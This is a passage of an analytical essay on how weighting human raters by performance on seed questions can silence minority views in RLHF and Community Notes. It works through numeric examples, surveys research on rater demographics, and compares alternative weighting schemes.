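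Such a test rewards people for understanding a disagreement, whichever side they take. It would help a developer choose people to write guidelines or explain why an answer might hurt. It would not show which message the model should send when it can send only one. Cooke and Goossens would leave that choice to a census or a political consensus, where performance on seed questions has no role.

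## How weighting can treat one group's taste as competence

Scoring raters on test items with disputed answers can shift a large share of the influence to those who agree with whoever wrote the answer key, even if all the raters are equally careful.

Suppose 60% of raters belong to group A and 40% to group B. Each rater follows their own group's view 90% of the time and makes a mistake the other 10%. The groups disagree on 40% of the seeds, and the answer key always matches A's view. A's raters score 90%. B's raters score 90% where the groups agree but only 10% where they disagree, so their overall score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%.

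The log-odds formula gives each A rater a weight of 2.20 and each B rater 0.32. B's share of the total weight is

(0.4 × 0.32) / (0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 2.20) = 0.09

Group B makes up two fifths of the raters but now has 9% of the influence. If the answer key had matched B's view instead, the same answers would have given B 82%.

The loss depends on how many seeds divide the groups.

| Seeds on which the groups disagree | B's score | Weight per B rater | B's share of influence |
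|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 40% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 32% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

Using more seeds doesn't help, because it only measures the 58% more precisely.

Training then widens the gap. With equal weights, a reward model learns that raters choose A's preferred answer on 58% of disputed pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.32. With performance weights, the learned share is 83% and the score gap is 1.58. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 0.25, as in the earlier example, reinforcement learning makes A's answer about four times as likely as B's with equal weights and about 550 times as likely with performance weights.

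A developer can't tell from the scores whether this is a mistake. If the disputed seeds were about South African politics and B's raters all believed an outdated fact, a weight of 0.32 would be reasonable. When most of B's raters miss the same questions, the developer can rule out carelessness, but a shared misconception and a shared value produce the same pattern.

### How the answer key comes to favour one group

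Hiring is the best-documented way that one group's taste can be treated as competence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers labelled test material themselves, then measured how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts. Since they couldn't legally hire by demographic group, they asked candidates to name the cultural groups whose sensitive topics they felt able to recognise.

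If raters were as careful as those in the two-group example, any group that disagreed with the staff on more than about 19% of the test pairs would score below OpenAI's soft cut-off of 75% on average. About 80% of A's raters and almost none of B's would meet Meta's stricter pass mark for Llama 2.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. But they have evidence that screening the raters changed little. A second set of raters, hired from the same vendors without screening, ranked the models much as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters.

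That is reassuring about ordinary tasks but less so about values, because only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content and about 1% asked for a moral judgment. Two pools from the same vendors may also have had much the same views to begin with.

Reviews of the field describe similar selection as normal practice. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers keep only the raters who agree closely with experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes making "super raters" of those who agree most with researchers.

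A cut-off can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. Suppose two equally large groups average 74% and 70% agreement with the staff, and individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of eight points. Log-odds weights based on the group averages would give the second group 45% of the influence. If the developer hires only people above 75%, the second group makes up 37% of those hired. Among super raters above 85%, it makes up 26%.

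It is hard to tell how common such hiring is now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what developers had published about six model families up to September 2025. Nearly all the detail about choosing and training raters came from each family's first reports. OpenAI's documents after InstructGPT added nothing about rater selection, and Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen reports never described it. The cases of hiring for agreement that outsiders can examine date from 2022 and 2023.

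Weighting can also favor one group's reading of a dialect. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) cites earlier work by Sap and colleagues, which found that more conservative raters rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other raters did, but posts in African American English as more toxic. If the person who writes the answer key mistakes a friendly post in that dialect for a rude one, raters who understand it will lose marks for reading it correctly.

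Tests of language skill can have a similar effect. For Llama 2, Meta tested candidates' grammar and writing style, although Chalkidis notes that these tests may have applied only to people who wrote sample answers. A grammar test based on standard American English could exclude fluent speakers of other varieties. The benefit of testing language skill is also doubtful, given Li's null result for language ability.

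### The feedback loop

Models trained on earlier raters can also supply the answer key. Chalkidis quotes Meta as saying that models generated most of the training data for Llama 3, and notes that Meta used language-model classifiers to select good prompts and responses for Llama 4. OpenAI added some synthetic comparisons to the data for GPT-4's reward model.

If a developer also scores raters against such a model, the two-group example becomes a feedback loop, which can start even without biased staff. With equal weights, the first reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer A's answer on each disputed pair, so it always ranks A's answer higher. If the developer uses these rankings as the next answer key, the key agrees with A on every disputed pair, and B's share of the influence falls from 40% to 9% in one step.

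The second reward model learns a rate of 83% for A's answers on disputed pairs, close to the 90% it learns where the groups agree, so disputed questions now look almost settled. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose seeds by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. Their method would probably have skipped these pairs at 58% but might accept them at 83%. If the developer then stops hiring people who score below 75%, B's raters disappear from the pool, the rate rises to 90%, and the new data no longer show the disagreement.

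The loop is weaker if the key preserves the spread of opinion. Suppose the developer samples each answer in the key from the model's probabilities, so that A's answer counts as correct on 58% of the disputed seeds. B's share still falls to 34% in the first round and settles at about 27% after many rounds, because the larger group starts with an advantage and each round adds to it.

These figures come from arithmetic, not from measurements at a real developer. New raters, new staff or factual checks could interrupt the loop. AI judges that follow written principles depend less on past raters, but the developer usually writes the principles.

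### How much raters' backgrounds matter

How much this matters depends on how often raters' judgments divide along group lines. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from.

They first fitted a model that allowed for some raters being stricter and some items being worse than others, then tested how much of the variation between raters group membership could explain. Age, gender and ethnicity explained about 5% on average. Cultural zone, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, also explained about 5% on average, but its share ranged from 0.4% to 18% across the eight datasets. Adding cultural zone to demographics significantly improved the predictions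 in six of them. Together, demographics and cultural zone leave about nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

Groups that differ little on average can still disagree sharply on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues also sorted countries into four blocs by their values and looked for items that only one bloc would consider unsafe. These made up 11% to 14% of items in four of the larger datasets. One was a comment saying that the Roman Catholic Church needed to "wise up". All five raters from a more traditional bloc marked it as offensive, but none of the eight from the more secular bloc did.

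Some of these disagreements are probably due to chance, because a bloc needed only three votes on an item, and two of them could be enough to classify it as unsafe. With a stricter threshold, the overall rate fell to about 3%. If two groups disagreed on 10% of seeds, the table above suggests that a 40% minority would keep 32% of the influence. That loss is meaningful but much smaller than in the main example. Seeds about refusals or religion could divide raters more often.

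In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person judged five answers on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. Seven of the 20 demographic effects in their summary were significant. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them as 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. Black participants rated answers as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

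The differences are probably smaller than those percentages suggest. Ali and colleagues used a statistical model that normally measures changes in the odds of a higher rating. If the percentages are changes in odds, a man would have a 45% chance of rating an answer above some level of toxicity where a woman has a 50% chance. The 58% difference in sensitivity would be a change from 50% to 61%. The answers also came from a model without safety training, so they may have divided people more than ordinary answers would.

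The differences carried over into training when Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on ratings from liberals, White people and women differed from those trained on ratings from conservatives, Black people and men, respectively, by 3 to 5 percentage points in toxicity or emotional awareness. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal, unlike those in the example.

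By contrast, Maurer and colleagues found that no rater characteristic, such as age, gender or education, had a clear effect by itself in either of the two datasets they examined in detail. One covered offensive comments and had 262 raters, and the other covered hate speech and had 1,385. An earlier analysis of the first dataset had found such effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest they may have found none because they accounted for each rater's general strictness. Without that adjustment, an analysis can count 50 ratings from one strict older man as 50 separate pieces of evidence about older men.

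Their method also shrinks small, uncertain effects toward zero, so it could miss weak ones, but it did find effects for particular combinations of factors. Hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness scores more than younger raters'. In the hate-speech data, age differences were largest among people at the political extremes, where older conservatives gave lower ratings and older liberals gave higher ones.

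In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), chatbot safety ratings had the weakest demographic signal of the datasets compared. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, but the association was weak (τ = −0.14, where 0 means no association). The association barely changed after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related items, so women's reactions to how the images showed women don't explain it.

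This evidence makes it unlikely that weighting would usually silence a whole age group or gender. But weighting may still be unsafe, because the groups it silences may not be demographic. Saakyan and colleagues cite *Beyond Demographics* (2025) and other work showing that individual rating habits and moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do. In a larger dataset that Maurer and colleagues split in half, concern for protecting vulnerable people was the only rater characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both halves. A developer could balance age, gender and ethnicity perfectly and still give low weights to nearly everyone who cares less about protecting vulnerable people, or to nearly everyone who cares more.

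Language models may not be able to supply the missing views. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict the safety judgments of each cultural bloc. On the only dataset that covered all four blocs, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". But the models were small, and stronger ones might do better.

### Should people who know more have more votes?

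Political philosophers have long debated a similar proposal for elections. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill suggested giving everyone at least one vote and educated people several votes. David Estlund calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy" and argues against it in *Democratic Authority* (2008).

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. A doctor, for example, may know what you should eat without having the authority to decide what you eat. For Estlund, political authority needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

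Estlund also argues that a test of competence may select people who share a bias. Educated voters might come disproportionately from one race or class, and the harm from their shared biases could outweigh the benefit of their education. A defender of extra votes for the educated could adjust the weights to correct for race and class. Estlund replies that the selected group might share other biases that nobody has identified and so nobody can correct for. He doesn't need to prove that such biases exist, because a reasonable suspicion is enough for someone to reject the arrangement.

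This objection applies well to raters. If attitudes divide them more than demographics do, the traits most likely to cause trouble are ones a developer can't easily balance.

Jason Brennan defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), where he compares voters to a jury. It would be unjust to punish a defendant if the jury had ignored the evidence, and he thinks citizens have a similar claim not to be governed by incompetent decisions. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018), he argues that the worry about unrepresentative voters doesn't defeat every version of epistocracy. In one version, everyone votes, takes a short factual quiz and reports their demographic background. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had known the answers.

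That would avoid shrinking a group's share just because its members score badly. But the estimate depends on someone's choice of quiz, and it assumes that a group's well-informed members differ from the rest only in what they know. If they also differ in temperament or wealth, the method attributes their preferences to people who might not share them even with the same information.

Thomas Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-First Century* (2018), proposes weighting votes by competence, measured without any objective standard of correctness. This avoids arguments about which answers are correct, but like methods that infer raters' reliability from consensus, it can mistake a principled minority for a careless one.

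Brennan's jury argument is persuasive for factual errors. Someone who asks about a drug interaction has good reason to object if raters who missed a dangerous mistake outvoted the one who caught it. The argument is much weaker for a choice between a religious and a secular message of sympathy, because raters who prefer either message have not overlooked any evidence.

Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, similarly distinguish between finding the truth and reaching a result that everyone can accept. If the aim is truth, even letting one person decide could be acceptable, provided that person is by far the most competent. When everyone must be able to accept the result, it matters whether each person's opinion received due consideration. They say unequal weights suit tasks where people can demonstrate the right answer, and equal weights are especially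 important where expertise is hard to identify.

The analogy with voting is imperfect because nobody has a right to be a rater. The people with a complaint are users who share B's views and never took the test. They can switch to another product, but that won't help much if its developer chose raters the same way.

### Equal weights are not neutral

Equal weights also favour whichever groups the developer over-recruited. If half of a product's users share B's view but only 40% of the raters do, equal weights give that view too little influence. Real pools can be much more lopsided. In one of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues studied, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone.

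Anthropic's early work shows that feedback can favor one group's taste even when raters aren't selected by agreement. Chalkidis reports that the company did not filter its 2022 raters by agreement and hoped for diverse views. But it picked the most prolific workers, all of whom were in the United States and 68% of whom were White. The data therefore partly reflect the preferences of people with the most time for the work.

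Equal weights also favour people who answer carelessly. Random clicking mostly makes preferences look weaker, but careless people who follow the same shortcut can decide the outcome. Suppose 20% of the pool always chooses the longer answer, perhaps without reading either, and the other 80% splits between A and B in the same proportions as before. When A's preferred answer is longer, it gets 66% of the votes on a disputed pair. When B's is longer, A's gets only 46% and loses, even though most of the careful people chose it.

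Carelessness may also affect one group more than another. If a badly translated interface causes B's raters to follow their own view only 60% of the time, A's share of the vote on disputed pairs rises from 58% to 70% under equal weights. Performance weights would make this worse, because the interface would also lower B's scores on the seeds. The developer should fix the translation.

Keeping inconsistent raters is not neutral either. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, including them makes the harm ratings more permissive.

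Equal weights also take a side, so the better defence of them is that their faults are easier to find. A developer can compare the pool of raters with the users, and can use seeded test items with undisputed answers to catch raters who always choose the longer answer. When the answer key contains disputed values, disagreement is recorded as error in the developer's own records, so weights based on that key will look justified to anyone who later checks the raters' accuracy.

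## Weighting schemes that protect minority judgments

In the two-group example, a disputed answer key cut group B's influence from 40% to 9%. A developer can avoid most of that loss while still giving careless or ill-informed raters less weight, but every method has a drawback.

### Weighting only the factual part

The developer can split a comparison into a factual question and a value question. For the two replies to the user whose father died of a heart attack, raters would first mark any unsupported claims. The developer weights these votes by the raters' records on factual seeds and shows everyone the result. Raters then say which reply is kinder, and those votes count equally. A rater who liked the comforting reply only because they thought it was true can change their mind, while one who puts comfort above accuracy still has a full vote.

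If the pair needs a single score, the developer can add the two parts:

score = a × factual score + b × value score

Suppose one reply scores 1 point higher on accuracy and the other scores 1.5 points higher on kindness. The kinder reply wins if accuracy and kindness have equal weight (a = b), and the more accurate reply wins if accuracy has twice the weight (a = 2b). Records of raters' skill can't determine the ratio of a to b, because choosing it means deciding how much accuracy matters compared with kindness.

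People can separate the factual and value parts of a judgment fairly reliably, at least in written comments. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied suggestions for improving fact-checking notes that an AI had drafted. Two of the researchers sorted 100 suggestions by intent, such as challenging a claim or making a value judgment, and agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Preference pairs may be harder to split. Whether a true statement is misleading, for example, depends partly on what the reader ought to be told. Asking about each part separately also takes more of each rater's time.

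### Own-group scores and fixed shares

If the seeds include value questions, the developer can score raters against a key written by their own group and then fix the group's total influence:

weight of rater j = S × v_j / (sum of v over everyone in j's group)

Here S is the group's share and v_j is the log-odds weight for j's score on the group's key. In the two-group example, raters in both groups follow their own group's view 90% of the time, so everyone has a v of 2.20. B's share is (0.4 × 2.20)/(0.4 × 2.20 + 0.6 × 2.20), or 40%.

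Own-group scoring restores B's 40% share of the influence only because the groups are equally careful. If a badly translated interface lowers B's scores to 60%, v falls to 0.41 for B's raters, and without a fixed share they would have 11% of the influence. Fixing S at 0.4 keeps their share at 40%.

Skill still matters within each group. Suppose half of group B's raters follow the group's view 90% of the time and the other half 60%. With equal weights, B's votes match its view 75% of the time. Own-group weights give the more reliable half 84% of B's total weight, which raises the match to 85%.

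Even if B has a fixed share of the weight, the reward model still ranks A's preferred answers first on disputed pairs when everyone is equally careful, just as it does with equal weights.

The method also protects mistakes. If B's raters all believe an outdated fact about South African politics, B's key will mark it as correct, so factual seeds need one key for everyone. If B is split 60 to 40 on refusals, a key based on B's majority will mark the other 40 percent as wrong, which repeats the original problem within B.

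Large adjustments make the results noisier. Suppose B supplies 10 of 100 raters but gets 40% of the influence. Each B rater then counts as much as six A raters. The usual formula for the effective number of raters, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives 50, half the actual number. Recruiting more B raters is better if the developer can find them.

### Capping the weights

A cap limits the ratio between the highest and lowest weight, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. If a group makes up a share s of the raters, everyone judges the same number of pairs, and the cap is R, the group's influence can't fall below

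s / (s + R(1 − s))

The table applies different caps to the original two-group example, with A's view as the key, and to the earlier panel of one rater who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time.

| Highest weight / lowest weight | B's influence | Accuracy of the five-rater panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 40% | 79% |
| 2 | 25% | 84% |
| 3 | 18% | 89% |
| No cap | 9% | 90% |

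A cap of 3 keeps nearly all the benefit of weighting in the panel, because the strong rater then needs only one other rater's agreement to win. It also gives B twice the influence it would have without a cap, but B still loses more than half of its original influence. A cap therefore limits the damage from a biased key but doesn't undo it. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer excludes low scorers, because a weight of zero makes the ratio infinite.

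### Removing seeds that favour one group

The developer can also look for biased seeds and drop them. Test designers do this by checking for differential item functioning, which means that people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting a question right. Ghafouri and colleagues list this check among the tools for testing whether groups read a word like "helpful" differently.

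The usual procedure sorts raters into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands:

odds ratio = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

In each band, a and b are the numbers of A's raters who match and miss the key, c and d are the same numbers for B, and n is the total. A ratio of 1 means that equally able raters from A and B do equally well. If 90% of A's raters and 10% of B's get a disputed seed right, the ratio is 81.

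Measuring ability by the total score would make even the undisputed seeds look biased. B's raters score 58% in the example, so the developer would compare them with A raters who score 58% because they are careless. These A raters get 58% of both kinds of seed right, while B's raters get 90% of the undisputed seeds right and 10% of the disputed ones. The disputed seeds would look biased against B, with a ratio of about 12, and the undisputed seeds would look biased against A, with a ratio of about 0.15. To avoid this, the developer has to sort raters by their scores on a few seeds known to be fair, such as programs whose output anyone can check.

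Dropping the disputed seeds leaves both groups with scores of 90% and returns B's influence to 40%. But subtle bias is hard to detect. Finding a seed that 90% of one group and 80% of the other get right takes about 200 raters from each group. Testing 100 fair seeds at the usual 5% level will also flag about five by chance. A shared misconception can produce a high ratio too, so someone should check the evidence for the answer key before dropping a seed.

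The test works only for groups that the developer has recorded. Moral attitudes seem to predict safety judgments better than age or gender does, so the most important groups may be missing from the records.

### Community Notes

On Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system infers opposing camps from the ratings themselves. It shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, a principle called bridging.

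The system uses matrix factorisation, which summarises a huge table of raters and notes with a few numbers for each:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's generosity, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. On X, that scale mostly runs from political left to right. The fitting procedure minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have an i_n of at least 0.40, have an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks.

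Suppose μ is 0.3, and raters of average generosity sit at +1 or −1 on the scale. If raters from both camps call a note helpful, only the note's helpfulness can explain why the ratings are 0.7 above average, so i_n is 0.7. If only the +1 camp has rated it, a shared viewpoint could also explain the high ratings. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the fit assigns one sixth of the 0.7 to helpfulness and the rest to viewpoint. This gives the note an i_n of 0.12 and an f_n of 0.58, so it fails both tests.

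The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it is equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so even the note that both camps like needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40.

X also uses raters' records. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of its documentation, defines rater helpfulness as

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of the rater's ratings that count, s is how many of them matched the note's final verdict, and h is the number of clearly abusive notes the rater called helpful. A rating counts only if the note eventually got a verdict and the rater judged it within 48 hours and before the verdict appeared. Someone who matched 15 of 20 verdicts scores 0.75. One abusive note lowers that to 0.25. People below 0.66 are left out of a second round of scoring, which decides the result. This is a filter, since it doesn't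 give a rater with 0.95 more weight than one with 0.70.

In principle, the filter is fair to group B. Notes that split the two groups should get no verdict, so they don't affect anyone's score. Both groups would match 90% of the remaining verdicts.

In practice, it may encourage conformity. In September 2022, X began to base permission to write notes on a similar score. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved toward the centre. They also gave 7.5 percentage points less of their attention to controversial notes, relative to other raters. The cause is uncertain because X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time and Elon Musk bought the company that October. But the result is plausible, since a rater who expects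 to be outvoted can protect their score by skipping the note.

### Better ways to score the raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are. They fit the model once, measure how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions, and fit it again with weights of

1 / (average squared error for that rater)

A consistent dissenter keeps full influence because the model already accounts for their viewpoint. The method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by about 6% and the median error by 28%.

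Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that such weights favour the wrong people because they reward predictability. Someone who always votes with their camp is very predictable, and so is someone who calls every note helpful. In X's data, more extreme raters received much higher weights. The objection is convincing, because a rater can be predictable without ever reading the notes.

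Their alternative multiplies a note's helpfulness by the rater's sensitivity to it, ρ:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

If d is what remains of a rating after subtracting the average, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term, the note's helpfulness is approximately

i_n = Σ(ρ_u × d) / (Σρ_u² + λ)

where λ is the penalty. A partisan who ignores quality gets a ρ near zero. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election and needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on heavily rated notes. With no independent key, accuracy here meant closeness to the estimate from many ratings.

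These schemes protect only the disagreements that their models include. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the standard Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings with two scales of viewpoint. The second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of left and right and improved predictions of new ratings. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided raters most on that scale.

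Some of the unpublished notes may be worse, since they got low helpfulness scores with either one scale or two. But a one-scale model doesn't record that a distinct group found them useful. A rater from that group could also get a low ρ for holding a consistent view. Goyal and colleagues answer that extra scales can add noise and report that their gains persist with two, but the number of scales still affects which minorities the system can recognise.

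### Other failures of Community Notes

Bridging is slow and leaves most proposed notes unpublished. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post. Notes in small languages are published less often because they attract fewer ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 7.76% of Greek notes were published, compared with 10.85% globally, but estimate that 11.68% would have been published if Greek notes had received as many ratings as others.

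The filter on raters can also fail. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus enough that the filter no longer caught them, and no helpful note was published. Even with honest raters, the system withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in every realistic condition tested. The exact numbers depend on the simulation.

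Laprevotte's proposed replacement counts each camp's support and opposition separately. It publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. It also limits how much any single rating can add, so no one account can dominate. On 857,256 past notes, the rule reproduced 75% of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. A more representative sample of raters judged the added notes about as helpful as those that X had published but the rule did not. But the rule relies on X's past decisions, so it may overlook the same kinds of notes.

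### Training AI writers on these ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training AI writers with a reward model that predicts how different types of users would rate a note. Developers could then see which types of users would rate a draft poorly before combining the predictions.

X has since trained an AI writer on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), describes a version of the Grok model trained further on what raters had found helpful. Another customised model predicts whether a draft will be rated helpful, and a third withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using 22% of all ratings. The team evaluated the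 system as a whole, so these figures don't show how much the training contributed.

People still decide which notes appear, but an AI that learns to predict verdicts will also learn to avoid notes that are likely to be rejected. If bridging on one scale holds back notes that divide people by trust in institutions, the AI will probably write fewer of them, and raters will have fewer chances to show that they want them.

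Separating ratings by rater viewpoint also helps with evaluation, because an overall average can hide differences between groups. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) posted 1,614 AI-written notes on X and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They conclude that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI's notes, but the estimated advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

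### Juries and separate reward models

A developer can also model each rater and choose who decides, instead of looking for agreement between groups. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to toxic comments. Its system learns to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The developer sets the number of jury seats for each group, and the system repeatedly fills them with random members of those groups, averages each jury's predicted labels, and takes the median of those averages.

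Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with this system. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset implied, which changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

Giving a minority seats on a jury doesn't by itself protect its judgments. In the two-group example, a jury with three A raters and two B raters chooses A's answer on a disputed pair 78% of the time. If the developer takes the most common verdict of many such juries, A's answer is chosen every time. Gordon and colleagues' interface shows how each juror voted, which at least makes the dissent visible.

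*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the jury idea to reward models. Learning a full model for each rater would take too much data, so it learns K shared scoring functions and a mix of them for each person:

score for rater n = w_n1 × V_1 + w_n2 × V_2 + … + w_nK × V_K

Each rater's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the method learns them with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike a negative sensitivity, it never reverses anyone's votes. But if K, the number of shared functions, is small, an unusual view may not match any mixture of them.

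When there are a few large groups, the developer can train a separate reward model on each group's pairs and combine the scores by a stated rule. Suppose A's and B's models score three answers as follows.

| Answer | A's model | B's model | 60/40 average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 3 | −1 | 1.4 | −1 |
| B's favourite | −1 | 3 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Compromise | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

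Averaging the scores selects A's favourite. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score selects the compromise, but it would let a group of 1% block almost anything.

The minimum rule also depends on where zero falls on each reward model's scale, which is arbitrary because only score differences affect the model's predictions. Adding 3 to all of B's scores would leave the predictions unchanged, but the minimum rule would then select A's favourite. The developer has to fix a common zero, for example by giving the same neutral answer a score of 0 in both models. Averages don't have this problem, but they give more influence to groups with more careful raters, because careless choices shrink the gaps between a group's scores.

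### The choices that remain

All of these methods still require someone to choose whom to protect and how much. B's share could be 40% because B makes up 40% of the raters, 50% because half of the users agree with B, or higher if the answers affect B most. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women and Black people a central place on juries about toxic comments because harassment often targets them. That argument is reasonable, but seed questions can't test it because it is about fairness.

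How the developer draws the groups matters as much. If groups A and B get equal shares, B has half the influence. If the developer splits B into two groups and gives all three equal shares, B's raters have two thirds, although no rater has changed their mind. Methods that avoid named groups require similar choices about the size of a cap or the number of viewpoint scales.

Someone also has to decide which questions should be weighted by skill. Specialists are the natural choice for writing answer keys to factual questions, but they have no special claim to decide which questions are factual or how much influence each group gets. A company can decide these things for its own house style. For a model that millions of people ask about religion, discipline or grief, a panel of users and other affected people would have a better claim to decide. Cooke and Goossens's condition for rational consensus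 applies here too, so the panel should agree on the groups, shares and rules before anyone knows which answers will win.

Whoever decides, outsiders can check the result only if the developer publishes enough about it:

- who wrote each answer key, and whether it rests on evidence, a policy or a group's preferences;
- the formula for the weights, with any cap or cut-off;
- each group's share of the users, the raters and the total weight;
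- how often the weights changed the winning answer, and whom the change favoured;
- how each group rates the finished model.

X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, which allowed outside researchers to discover the second scale of viewpoints and measure the signs of conformity. Openness also helps people who want to cheat, and Laprevotte cites evidence that accounts can gain influence on X by faking agreement across camps. A developer would have to withhold seeds that are still in use and avoid publishing figures for groups so small that the figures would identify individuals. It could release seeds after retiring them and let an independent auditor inspect the current ones.
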